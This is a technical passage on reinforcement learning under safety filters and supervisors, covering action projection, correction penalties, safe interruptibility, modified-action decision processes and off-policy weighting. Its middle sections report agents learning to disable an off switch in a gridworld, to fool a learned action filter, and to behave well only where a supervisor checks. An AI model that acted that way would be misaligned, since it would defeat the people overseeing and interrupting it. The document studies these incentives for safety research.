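*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls the cause "action aliasing". All proposals beyond the boundary on the same line perpendicular to it lead to the same executed action and so to the same outcome. A critic that predicts the value of each proposal should therefore predict the same value all along that line.

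Suppose the filter caps thrust at 1, the best thrust is 0.5, and the policy draws thrusts with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the mean is 1, half of the proposals fall below the cap, and the agent learns from their different outcomes to lower its thrust. If the mean is 2, only 2% fall below the cap. If the mean is 3, only about three in 100,000 do, and almost every sample earns the same reward. An agent with a mean of 3 flies at a thrust of 1 while the filter is on, but at about 3 if someone removes it.

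Even with the filter on, chattering is a problem: the drone moves in jerks as the controller repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter corrects it. Agents trained without a filter are especially prone to this because they never encountered its corrections during training. In the Crazyflie simulations, training with all three changes and $\alpha = 1$ cut the roughness of the commands by more than half compared with ordinary training without a penalty. Penalising violations also made the commands smoother.

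### Penalising the size of the correction

A penalty that grows with the correction pushes the agent out of the flat region. In the thrust example with a mean of 3, a penalty of $w$ times the squared correction contributes about $-4w$ to the gradient, so the agent lowers its thrust. A fixed penalty $c$ for each intervention contributes only about $-0.0003c$, because the filter intervenes on practically every step and a slightly lower mean barely changes that. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried different penalties and got their best results by penalizing the squared correction.

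The penalty weight $\alpha$ determines how well the agent learns to fly without the filter. At $\alpha = 10$, the average return was the same with and without the filter, though the results without it varied widely (standard deviation 50). Even at $\alpha = 100$, removing the filter led to violations.

Setting $\alpha = 100$ lowered the return with the filter by 12 points compared with $\alpha = 1$, even though in principle the penalty should not affect the best agent, which never needs a correction. This is probably because PPO draws its actions at random during training. If the mean is close to a limit, some proposals will exceed it and incur penalties, so the agent stays further from the limit.

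Another remedy adds the squared distance between the policy's mean action and its filtered version to the policy's loss, leaving the reward unchanged. This pulls proposed actions towards the safe set but stops at the boundary, where the distance is zero. The added loss also depends only on the current step, whereas a penalty in the reward lowers the value of any action that leads to corrections later, so it can move the policy further inside the safe set.

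### Differentiating through the filter

A program can also treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. This is common with deterministic policies, which output a single action instead of a distribution. Gros and colleagues derive the gradient for this case:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a A(s,a)\big], \tag{17}$$

where $M(s)$ is the derivative of the filter and the advantage is evaluated at the executed action. If the boundary is straight, $M$ keeps the part of a change that runs along it and deletes the part at right angles to it. An agent that pushes against a wall can therefore learn to slide along it but not to back away. At a corner between two walls, $M$ is zero in a two-dimensional problem, so the agent learns nothing.

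The flat region is now in the gradient instead of the critic, and it can do more harm there because the zeros in $M$ are exact. A learned critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors may happen to give the agent a useful slope.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* tested both approaches on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With TD3, which uses deterministic policies, treating the filter as part of the environment clearly worked better on every task except the pendulum. Several runs that differentiated through the filter failed to converge.

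Adding either the distance loss or a second critic that predicts future correction penalties fixed most of these failures. The better of the two versions matched or beat the environment approach with penalties on every task, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The comparison used the best of four penalty weights for each method.

The same paper proves that both approaches produce identical updates at every step when the policy is stochastic and the critic estimates only the value of states. Its experiments used A2C, an actor-critic method related to PPO but without clipping. Correction penalties helped A2C considerably on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks but slightly lowered its return in navigation, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles.

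Yang and colleagues' differentiable shield, designed for finite lists of actions, multiplies each action's probability by the chance that it is safe, as in (11). Suppose a car's sensors indicate an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating then has a 28% chance of being safe, so the shield multiplies its probability by 0.28 before rescaling. The car may still accelerate, and if that brings a high reward, the policy gradient will make accelerating more likely.

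Yang and colleagues therefore add a loss of $-\log P(\text{safe}\mid s)$, where $P$ is the probability that the shielded policy's next action is safe. This loss discourages risky actions even when they earn high reward. If the shield identifies safe actions with certainty, the loss is zero and the method reduces to a mask.

### A proof that filtering need not cost performance

Despite the dependence and the flat regions, a filter need not limit what an agent can ultimately achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this by comparing the best return in the filtered environment with the best return of any policy that never enters a failure state.

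The filtered optimum equals the safe optimum. Every policy is safe when it runs through the filter, so the filtered optimum cannot be higher. The filter also leaves safe actions unchanged, so the best safe policy earns the same return with or without it. The argument holds for any safe replacement action, not just the nearest one.

However, the theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action could take the robot out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. An overcautious filter does not qualify because it blocks some safe actions that may be needed for the best return. Every episode must also start inside the set, the rewards must be bounded, the environment and the filter must not change over time, and the same filter must stay on after training.

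Oh and colleagues also show that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind converges on the filtered version too. PPO with a neural network has no convergence guarantee without a filter, so it doesn't gain one from this result. The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns, so flat regions could still slow learning.

The proof is also consistent with the finding of Gros and colleagues that filtering can make a learned policy suboptimal, because their warning concerns learning that ignores the filter. For example, the return of the Crazyflie agents trained without a filter fell from 222.1 to 200.2 when the filter was on.

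Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, using Soft Actor-Critic. One of their filters accepted an action only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop safely afterwards. In five runs per task, agents trained with this filter never violated a limit, and they earned at least as much reward as agents trained without one. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations.

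### PPO with learned filters

Two robotics papers from 2026 train PPO with filters that use neural networks to estimate which actions are safe. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic that predicts the worst harm that will follow an action, such as how far any part of a robot will intrude into a protected area. The filter learns to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm below a threshold.

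PPO computes its importance weights from the actions its policy proposes and its returns from the runs in which the filter is active, as (16) requires. The reward does not penalize corrections. A backup policy sometimes controls the robot to give the critic more varied data. Those trajectories are used to train the critic and the filter but are left out of the PPO update, because PPO's policy did not propose the actions.

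Zhang and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. Over 4,096 episodes, it stayed out of them 99.95% of the time, compared with 80.37% for a robot without a filter, and it kept 97% of the unfiltered return. A conventional filter at its best setting did nearly as well, reaching 99.71% with practically the same return, though the robot using it had not trained with it.

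When the simulated robot was also pushed, it stayed out of the protected area in 85% of episodes, the same rate as with the safest conventional filter and up from 22% with no filter. It earned less return than in either of those cases because it learned to fall away from the area when necessary. Zhang and colleagues also showed this behaviour on a real robot but did not collect statistics.

A more direct test of training through the filter used a simulated car. With filtered training, the average return was 19.2 and 100% of episodes were safe. When PPO trained without the filter's effects, the average return was 9.0 and 98.4% of episodes were safe. Each condition had three training runs.

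The theorem of Oh and colleagues does not guarantee these results, because the learned filter is imperfect and changes between policy updates. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem only to an ideal filter and state that their controller has no formal guarantee.

The other system, which Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, tested on a simulated four-legged robot, predicts whether the robot will fall within a set number of steps. The filter approximates the safety condition as a single linear inequality, $g^\top a \ge c$, where $g$ is the direction in which changing the action raises predicted safety fastest. The correction then has a simple formula:

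$$\Phi(s,a) = a + \frac{\max(0,\;c-g^\top a)}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\,g. \tag{18}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much several safety critics disagree, and $\lambda$ controls how much that disagreement weakens the correction. The formula is quick to compute and differentiate, so the program need not solve an optimisation problem numerically at every step.

Ju and colleagues add an anticipation loss to PPO. This loss is the squared distance between the policy's mean action and the filtered action. Like the distance loss described earlier, it trains the policy to propose actions that need smaller corrections. Their program stores both the proposed and the executed action, but the paper does not specify which one enters PPO's importance weight. According to (16), it should be the proposed action.

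When the researchers disturbed the robot with pushes or random changes to its commands, it completed more episodes than robots trained with PPO alone or with PPO and a filter with only a one-step lookahead. A half-second lookahead worked best, while a full second tended to make the filter overcautious. These comparisons change both the filter and the training loss, so they do not show how much the anticipation loss contributed.

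## Interrupted agents: what each algorithm learns about its supervisor

A robot trained with the gradient in (16) maximises its return with the filter on. If it could get a higher return by disabling the filter, the same gradient would train it to do so. An unbiased gradient therefore does not guarantee that the agent will not interfere with its supervisor.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied this problem for agents that a person sometimes has to stop. They describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outdoors and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort, although its owner cares more about the outdoor job.

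### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy. The agent executes actions from the mixture

$$\dot\pi_t(a\mid s) = u_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a\mid s) + \big(1-u_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s). \tag{19}$$

Here $I(s)$ is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is the policy the agent follows when interrupted (such as standing still), and $u_t$ caps the chance that the interruption takes effect. An algorithm is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and $\pi_{\text{int}}$, some sequence of caps rising to 1 still lets the agent's own policy $\pi$ become optimal for the task without interruptions. Such an agent eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again.

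The cap has to start below 1 because constant interruptions could prevent the agent from ever trying some actions. Suppose on its $n$-th visit to a state the agent explores at random with probability $c/\sqrt n$, and an interruption fails with probability at least $c'/\sqrt n$. The agent then tries each action with probability at least a constant times $1/n$. The sum of $1/n$ is infinite, so the agent tries every action infinitely often even as interruptions become almost certain.

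Under this condition, Q-learning is safely interruptible because its target uses the best next action, regardless of who chooses the actual one, but Sarsa is not safely interruptible. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one state, or 1 per step by moving to a second state where the supervisor sometimes forces an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if the supervisor intervenes at least half the time. Sarsa learns the values under interruption, so it stays in the first state.

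Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa fixes this by drawing the next action in its target from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the agent executed. They also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic computable environment. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that a supervisor can interrupt separately.

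Many real supervisors violate the exploration condition. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) compares two rules for a robot on a four-by-four grid. One rule forbids moving right twice in a row. The robot can still try every action in every cell, because the ban applies only when its last move was to the right. The other rule allows a move right only after two moves up, so the robot can never move right from the bottom two rows, and its value estimates may never reach those of the unrestricted task.

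Ignoring the supervisor can also reduce the agent's reward. In the two-state example, Q-learning took an action that led to a forced loss because its value estimates left out the bad adviser's effect.

### Modified-action decision processes

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covers a wider class of supervisors with the modified-action Markov decision process, which adds a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ to the standard model. This function gives the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Without a supervisor, $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)=\pi(a\mid s)$. The mixture in (19), masks and faulty motors are all special cases. Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's network before letting it act.

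In an ordinary decision process, several definitions of the best policy give the same answer. When $P_A$ changes the actions, the answers differ, and each algorithm optimizes for the definition implied by its update rule.

Reward maximisation means finding the policy with the highest expected return under supervision. Evolution strategies do this directly by trying variations of a policy and moving towards those that score well, without analysing individual steps. Such an algorithm can escape the supervisor in two ways. It can steer towards states where the supervisor interferes less, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive, or it can change its policy so that the supervisor does not react, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter.

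Q-learning instead solves the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]. \tag{20}$$

The equation that Q-learning solves does not include $P_A$, so its solution is the best policy for the environment without the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a table of values converges to this solution if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result to supervisors who react to the policy. The agent has neither of the two incentives to escape, but it also cannot learn to avoid damage that would impair its later actions.

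Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of one next action $a'$, which under supervision can be either the proposed action or the executed one. Proposed-action Sarsa (Langlois and Everitt's Virtual Sarsa) draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and converges to the same values as Q-learning as its exploration fades. Executed-action Sarsa (their Empirical Sarsa) uses the action that the agent carries out next, so its values include the supervisor's future interference. It still chooses the action with the highest value as though nobody could replace that action, so it has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

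Executed-action Sarsa may also have no policy to converge to. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, with a discount factor of 0.9. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy picks action 3 with probability 1. While that probability is below 1, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always pick it. Once it does, the supervisor intervenes and action 3's value falls to $1 - 0.9\times 2 = -0.8$, which makes action 1 better again.

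### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes two small tasks in which the environment changes the agent's actions. In both, reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In the off-switch task, the agent must pass through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which leaves it stuck until the episode ends. It can first take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports returns of 42 for an uninterrupted direct trip and 38 for a trip via the button. An interrupted episode returns about −100, so the direct route averages about −29. Pressing the button gives a much higher average return, but the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

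In the whisky task, a flask on the direct route to the gold gives an extra reward of 5, but after drinking from it, the agent acts at random 90% of the time. Walking around the flask earns a return of 44, while drinking typically earns about 1. Here the designers want the agent to foresee the interference and avoid it.

Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times on each task and kept the best 15 runs. A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a deep variant of Q-learning, did not learn to press it as long as its updates used the action that was executed rather than the one it had proposed. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with a Sarsa update avoided it.

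The number of steps over which Rainbow adds up rewards before using its value estimate could have reversed the whisky result. The standard algorithm uses several steps. With three, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the rewards it added up came from drunken actions. Leike and colleagues used a single step to keep this effect out of the comparison.

Langlois and Everitt tested simpler algorithms on slightly modified versions of both tasks. They shrank the whisky grid to four by two cells. Random moves do less harm on a grid that small, so they biased the drunken moves away from the gold.

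| Algorithm | Next action in the target | Presses the button? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest value | No | Yes |
| Proposed-action Sarsa | Drawn from the agent's policy | No | Yes |
| Executed-action Sarsa | The one the agent executes | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None | Yes | No |

For each algorithm, all ten final policies behaved the same way on each task. The number of runs is given as 15 in the paper's graphs, but as ten in its appendix and in Langlois and Everitt's code, *MAMDP Experiments*. The paper also gives the length of training as both 10 million and 100 million steps. Proposed-action Sarsa was less stable than the table suggests. Late in training on the off-switch task, some runs switched back and forth between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

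Every algorithm in the table gets one task right and the other wrong. Both tasks replace the agent's actions, and each algorithm either takes such replacements into account in both or ignores them in both. It receives no information that the designers approve of the interruption and disapprove of the drunkenness.

The programmer can supply that distinction by choosing which actions to log. If Q-learning records its proposed actions in the whisky task, it treats drunken stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the flask. If it records executed actions in the off-switch task, it ignores the interruption. This remedy does not work for supervisors who react to arbitrary features of the policy. In a third environment, with such a supervisor, the reward-maximising algorithm learned to behave well only where the supervisor was checking.

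Behaviour in these tasks can also mislead an observer. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on text versions of the grids without training them on the tasks. On the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum on the hidden safety measure. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. When the tile stopped it, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

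The whisky scores in the same study also warrant caution, because GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9, more than the 44 available without drinking. This suggests that it drank the whisky but its later moves were not random, so the task may not have tested what it was meant to. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with GRPO, a relative of PPO for language models, but not on either of these two tasks.

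### Why the on-policy label does not predict the response

Leike and colleagues attributed their results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. They argued that an off-policy algorithm learns the best policy "if it could be followed", while an on-policy algorithm adapts to the flaws in its own behaviour. Their experiments fit this account but included only the executed-action form of Sarsa.

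Proposed-action Sarsa ignores the supervisor just as Q-learning does, even though it is on-policy in the sense that the next action in its target comes from the agent's current policy. Executed-action Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they differ in whether they can learn to influence the supervisor through the policy itself.

Calling an algorithm on-policy or off-policy is no longer informative under supervision, because there are now two current policies, one that proposes actions and one that describes what the agent executes. A value-learning algorithm's response to supervision depends on which of the two supplies the next action in its target. The response of policy gradient depends on where the supervisor enters the return and the score.

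### A derivation for REINFORCE

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods such as REINFORCE can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues nevertheless list policy gradient among the algorithms that are not safely interruptible, and Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE to future work. The result below is derived from lines (1) to (5) and is not a published theorem.

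Let $a_t$ be the proposed action and $e_t$ the executed one, and let $K_\theta(e\mid s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor turns proposal $a$ into $e$. The subscript allows the supervisor's rule to depend on the policy's parameters. The probability of a run is then

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,K_\theta(e_t\mid s_t,a_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,e_t). \tag{21}$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating as in (4) gives the gradient of the return under supervision:

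$$\nabla J_{\text{sup}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[G_0\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[G_0\sum_t\nabla\log K_\theta(e_t\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{missing from REINFORCE}}. \tag{22}$$

If the supervisor's decision depends only on the state and the proposed action, $K$ does not contain $\theta$, so the second term is zero, just as the environment's dynamics dropped out in (4). REINFORCE with recorded proposals then follows the true gradient of the supervised return, which makes it one of the reward maximisers. It has an incentive to press the button and avoid the whisky, and it can come to depend on its supervisor, as the drones did on their filters. A2C's behaviour in the off-switch task fits this prediction.

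If the supervisor reacts to the whole policy, the second term is generally not zero, and computing it requires knowing how the supervisor's rule responds to $\theta$. REINFORCE omits this term, which treats the current rule as fixed. The agent can still learn to reach states where the supervisor interferes less, or to make proposals the supervisor accepts, but it receives no signal for changing its probabilities to make the supervisor more lenient.

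The two-action example, where A earns 1 and B earns 0.5, shows the effect of omitting this term. Suppose the supervisor forces B with probability $p$, the agent's own probability of proposing A, so that it intervenes more often as the agent comes to favour A. The supervised return is $0.5+0.5\,p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.625 when $p=0.5$. At that point the first term in (22) is $+0.0625$ and the missing term is $-0.0625$, so the true gradient is zero. REINFORCE uses only the first term, so it keeps raising $p$. The supervisor then intervenes more often, and the return falls towards 0.5.

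Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study the general case where the learner's policy changes the rewards and dynamics. They prove that repeatedly optimising a regularised objective converges, under certain assumptions, to a performatively stable policy, which is one that is optimal for the environment it creates. A stable policy does not always earn the highest return. In the example, the only stable policy is $p=1$, while the best is $p=0.5$.

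*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal policy instead, and its proof must handle an error term that disappears when the dynamics do not depend on the policy. Value-based methods face a related problem. They may fail to reach the optimal policy when rewards or transitions depend on the policy, according to the summary of earlier work by Bell and colleagues in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

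Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE once, on a problem with one state and three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The supervisor executes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(-3\pi(a))$, so it executes an action less often the more the agent favours it. To earn a high reward, the agent must therefore favour the worst action. Over 100 runs, evolution strategies put 65% of the probability on that action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa put all of it on the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE did worst, with 51% on the best action, 49% on the middle one and a reward of −0.54.

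In this problem the executed action does not depend on the individual proposal, so the first term in (22) is zero and the missing term is the whole gradient. When the policy is uniform, the true gradient with respect to the three logits is $(-\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac13)$. Recording proposals gives an average update of zero, while recording executed actions gives $(\tfrac13, 0, -\tfrac13)$, the negative of the true gradient.

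Langlois and Everitt do not specify which action their program recorded. The near-zero probability of the worst action suggests that it recorded the executed action. But with a softmax policy, no baseline and a uniform start, updating on the executed action would on average make the agent converge on the best action, so this does not explain the even split.

Dropping the overridden steps is not enough to make REINFORCE ignore an off switch, because it would still credit the agent's own choice to enter the corridor with the return of the interrupted episode. Orseau and Armstrong warn that dropping the interrupted episodes altogether is likely to introduce a bias.

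Suppose the agent takes the corridor in 50 of 100 episodes and the button in the other 50, and the supervisor interrupts 25 of the corridor episodes. If the update excludes those 25, the corridor contributes returns of $25\times42=1{,}050$ and the button contributes $50\times38=1{,}900$, so REINFORCE without a baseline favours the button. Counting each remaining corridor episode twice raises the corridor's total to 2,100, and the update then favours the corridor.

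## Importance weights: correcting for data from another policy

An uninterrupted trip through the corridor is twice as likely without the supervisor as with one, so each remaining corridor episode gets an importance weight of 2, which means counting it twice. Weights like this can in principle correct for any supervisor, teacher or outdated policy, if the programmer knows the probabilities and the data include every action that matters. But over long runs, the exact correction becomes so noisy that most algorithms apply only part of it.

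### Weighting a whole run

Equation (1) gives the probability of a run when the agent's policy chooses every action. If a behaviour policy $\beta$ chose them instead, the same equation holds with $\beta$ in place of $\pi_\theta$. The weight of the run is the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$W_{T-1} = \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t. \tag{23}$$

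The starting distribution and the environment's dynamics appear in both probabilities and cancel, so a program can compute the weight from the two policies alone. Multiplying each run's contribution by its weight gives the true gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\beta}\Big[W_{T-1}\, G_0\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]. \tag{24}$$

This corrects the choice of actions, the mix of states and the returns all at once.

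The formula contains more weights than it needs. A reward at step $k$ cannot depend on later actions, and each later weight averages to $\sum_a \beta\,(\pi_\theta/\beta) = 1$, so the program can leave those weights out. By (6), it can also leave out the scores of later actions. The result is the per-decision form:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\beta}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r_k\, W_k \sum_{t\le k}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big], \qquad W_k = \prod_{i=0}^{k} w_i. \tag{25}$$

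Early rewards now carry only a few weights, which reduces the noise. The last reward still carries all of them.

### How fast the weights degenerate

Suppose the behaviour policy takes action A with probability 0.25 and action B with probability 0.75, while the target policy takes each half the time. As in the two-action example, the weights are 2 for A and 2/3 for B. They average to 1, and their second moment, the average of their squares, is

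$$0.25\cdot 2^2 + 0.75\cdot\big(\tfrac23\big)^2 = \tfrac43.$$

Over 50 such steps the second moments multiply, and $(4/3)^{50}$ is about 1.8 million.

A typical run of the behaviour policy contains 12 or 13 A's and has a weight of about 0.001 or 0.0025. A typical run of the target policy contains 25 A's and has a weight of about 1,300. The behaviour policy produces a run with 25 or more A's only about once in 8,000 attempts. Most batches therefore contain only runs with tiny weights, and occasionally a single run determines the whole update.

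The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of runs:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}. \tag{26}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of runs, $N$, when all weights are equal, and 1 when one run has all the weight. For large $N$ it is roughly $N$ divided by the second moment of the weights. A thousand runs of ten steps are then worth about 56 on-policy runs. With 50 steps, it takes 1.8 million runs to match a single on-policy run. An estimate from a small batch can be misleadingly high, because the batch may contain none of the rare runs with large weights.

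### Coverage

Weighting requires that $\beta(a\mid s) > 0$ wherever $\pi_\theta(a\mid s) > 0$, in every state that the target policy can reach. A directive that always forces the same action violates this condition, and no choice of weights can correct for the missing actions.

In the two-action example with B forced on every step, the true gradient at even odds is $+0.125$. If A earned 0 instead of 1, the gradient would be $-0.125$, but the log would be identical. Any formula that uses only the log gives the same update in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

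The average weight is a partial check on coverage, because it should be 1 when coverage holds. Here every weight is 0.5, and the missing 0.5 is the probability that the agent's policy gives to A. The check is most useful for single steps, since the average weight of long runs usually falls below 1 in a finite batch even with coverage.

Proofs often assume more than coverage. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Degris, White and Sutton, 2012) assumes that the behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least $b_{\min} > 0$. No single weight can then exceed $1/b_{\min}$, but a product of 50 weights can still reach $b_{\min}^{-50}$.

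### Unknown behaviour probabilities

The denominator of each weight is the behaviour policy's probability for the executed action. Degris and colleagues note that this probability is typically available in large applications, which is true when the behaviour policy is a program, such as an old copy of the agent's network. When a person takes over the controls, we can record the action but not the probability that they would choose it.

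The programmer can fit a model to the person's past choices and use its estimated probabilities in the weights, but small errors multiply over a run. Suppose the policy being trained chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5, the person's true probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, and the model estimates 0.30 and 0.70. The average weight is then 0.952 per step instead of 1, and 0.087 over 50 steps. If the model instead estimates 0.20 and 0.80, the average weight over 50 steps is 88. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs corrects the overall scale, but the runs are still weighted incorrectly relative to one another.

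An intervener who reacts to the agent's proposals is even harder to model. In the notation of (21), the probability of executing $e$ is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,K(e\mid s,a)$. This probability changes whenever the agent's policy changes, even if the intervener's habits stay the same.

### Off-PAC: one weight per step

Degris and colleagues presented their algorithm, Off-PAC, as the first actor-critic method for off-policy data. It avoids the product of weights by changing the objective to

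$$J_\beta(\theta) = \sum_s d_\beta(s)\,V_\pi(s), \tag{27}$$

where $d_\beta(s)$ is the long-run share of time that the behaviour policy spends in state $s$. This is the return that the agent can expect if it takes over from the behaviour policy at a random moment. The objective suits an agent that receives control in the middle of a task, but it is less suitable for one that will run whole episodes alone.

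At each step the algorithm makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, w_t\,\big[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The weight corrects for the other policy having chosen the action in the current state. Later actions need no weights in this update because the critic $V$ estimates the target policy's expected return from the next state. The critic also learns from off-policy data, using a method designed to remain stable on such data.

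The update only approximates the gradient of (27). Differentiating $V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) Q_\pi(s,a)$ gives one term with $\nabla\pi_\theta$ and another with $\nabla Q_\pi$. Off-PAC omits the second term, which is hard to estimate from off-policy data. In the proof of the policy gradient theorem, unrolling the second term produces the policy's own state distribution. Without it, the update weights each state by how often the behaviour policy visits it.

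The approximation worked well in the original experiments. Off-PAC outperformed three value-based methods on three standard control problems, with a behaviour policy that chose actions uniformly at random. In a continuous grid world, it was the only method that learned to reach the goal reliably within 5,000 episodes.

The paper originally claimed convergence for general policies, but an erratum limits the results to policies with separate parameters for each state. The erratum credits Hamid Reza Maei with pointing out the problem. The approximate gradient is not the gradient of any function, so in general it may have no stable maximum to converge to.

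### A counterexample with three states

*An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) gives an example where Off-PAC's update makes a nearly optimal policy worse. From the start state, action A0 leads to state S1 and A1 leads to S2, both with no reward. A0 earns 2 in S1, A1 earns 1 in S2, and the other action in each state earns nothing. The policy receives the same input in S1 and S2, so it has to act the same way in both.

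The behaviour policy picks A1 three times as often as A0. It spends 12.5% of its time in S1, 37.5% in S2 and the rest in the start state. Off-PAC's update for A0 in the two shared states is therefore proportional to

$$0.125\cdot 2 - 0.375\cdot 1 = -0.125.$$

The agent learns to take A1 in S1, regardless of how often its own policy would reach S1. Once it takes A1 there, S2 gives more reward than S1, so it also learns to choose S2 from the start state.

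Imani and colleagues started with a policy that took A0 90% of the time in every state. That policy scores 1.08 on objective (27) without discounting, and the best available policy scores 1.25. Off-PAC's update, even with exact values in place of a learned critic, led to a policy that always takes A1 and scores 0.875.

Every action is weighted correctly, but the states occur in the wrong proportions. The same fault occurred in the earlier two-step example, where a supervisor's override at the first step reversed the update at the second.

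### Emphatic weights and state-distribution correction

Imani and colleagues proved that the exact gradient of (27) requires a different weight for each state, called the emphatic weight:

$$m(s') = d_\beta(s') + \gamma\sum_s m(s)\,\Pr(s\to s'\mid\pi_\theta). \tag{28}$$

Each state's weight is its own share of the data plus the discounted weight of the states from which the target policy would reach it. In the counterexample, the initial policy goes from the start state to S1 90% of the time, so S1's weight is $0.125 + 0.5\times0.9 = 0.575$ and S2's is 0.425. The update for A0 becomes $0.575\cdot2 - 0.425 = +0.725$, and the agent learns the best policy.

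An algorithm can estimate these weights during training with $F_t = 1 + \gamma\,w_{t-1}F_{t-1}$ and multiply each update by $F_t$. But $F_t$ contains products of past importance weights, which bring back the variance that Off-PAC avoided. The estimate also assumes a fixed policy, but in a long run the early weights come from policies that training has since changed. In an eleven-state version of the counterexample, estimated emphatic weights helped, but less than the exact ones. In a version with continuous actions, no variant with estimated weights did better than a deterministic method that did not reweight the states.

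One compromise is to multiply the update by $(1-\eta)+\eta F_t$. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives Off-PAC, and setting $\eta = 1$ gives the full correction. In the three-state problem, $\eta = 0.5$ was enough to reach the optimum.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) explains why Off-PAC often works without any of this. A flexible enough policy can make the gradient zero in every state at once, and it is then at a stationary point however the states are weighted. The weighting matters when states share parameters but call for different actions. A large neural network can often tell such states apart, but it may not early in training or when its inputs leave out something important.

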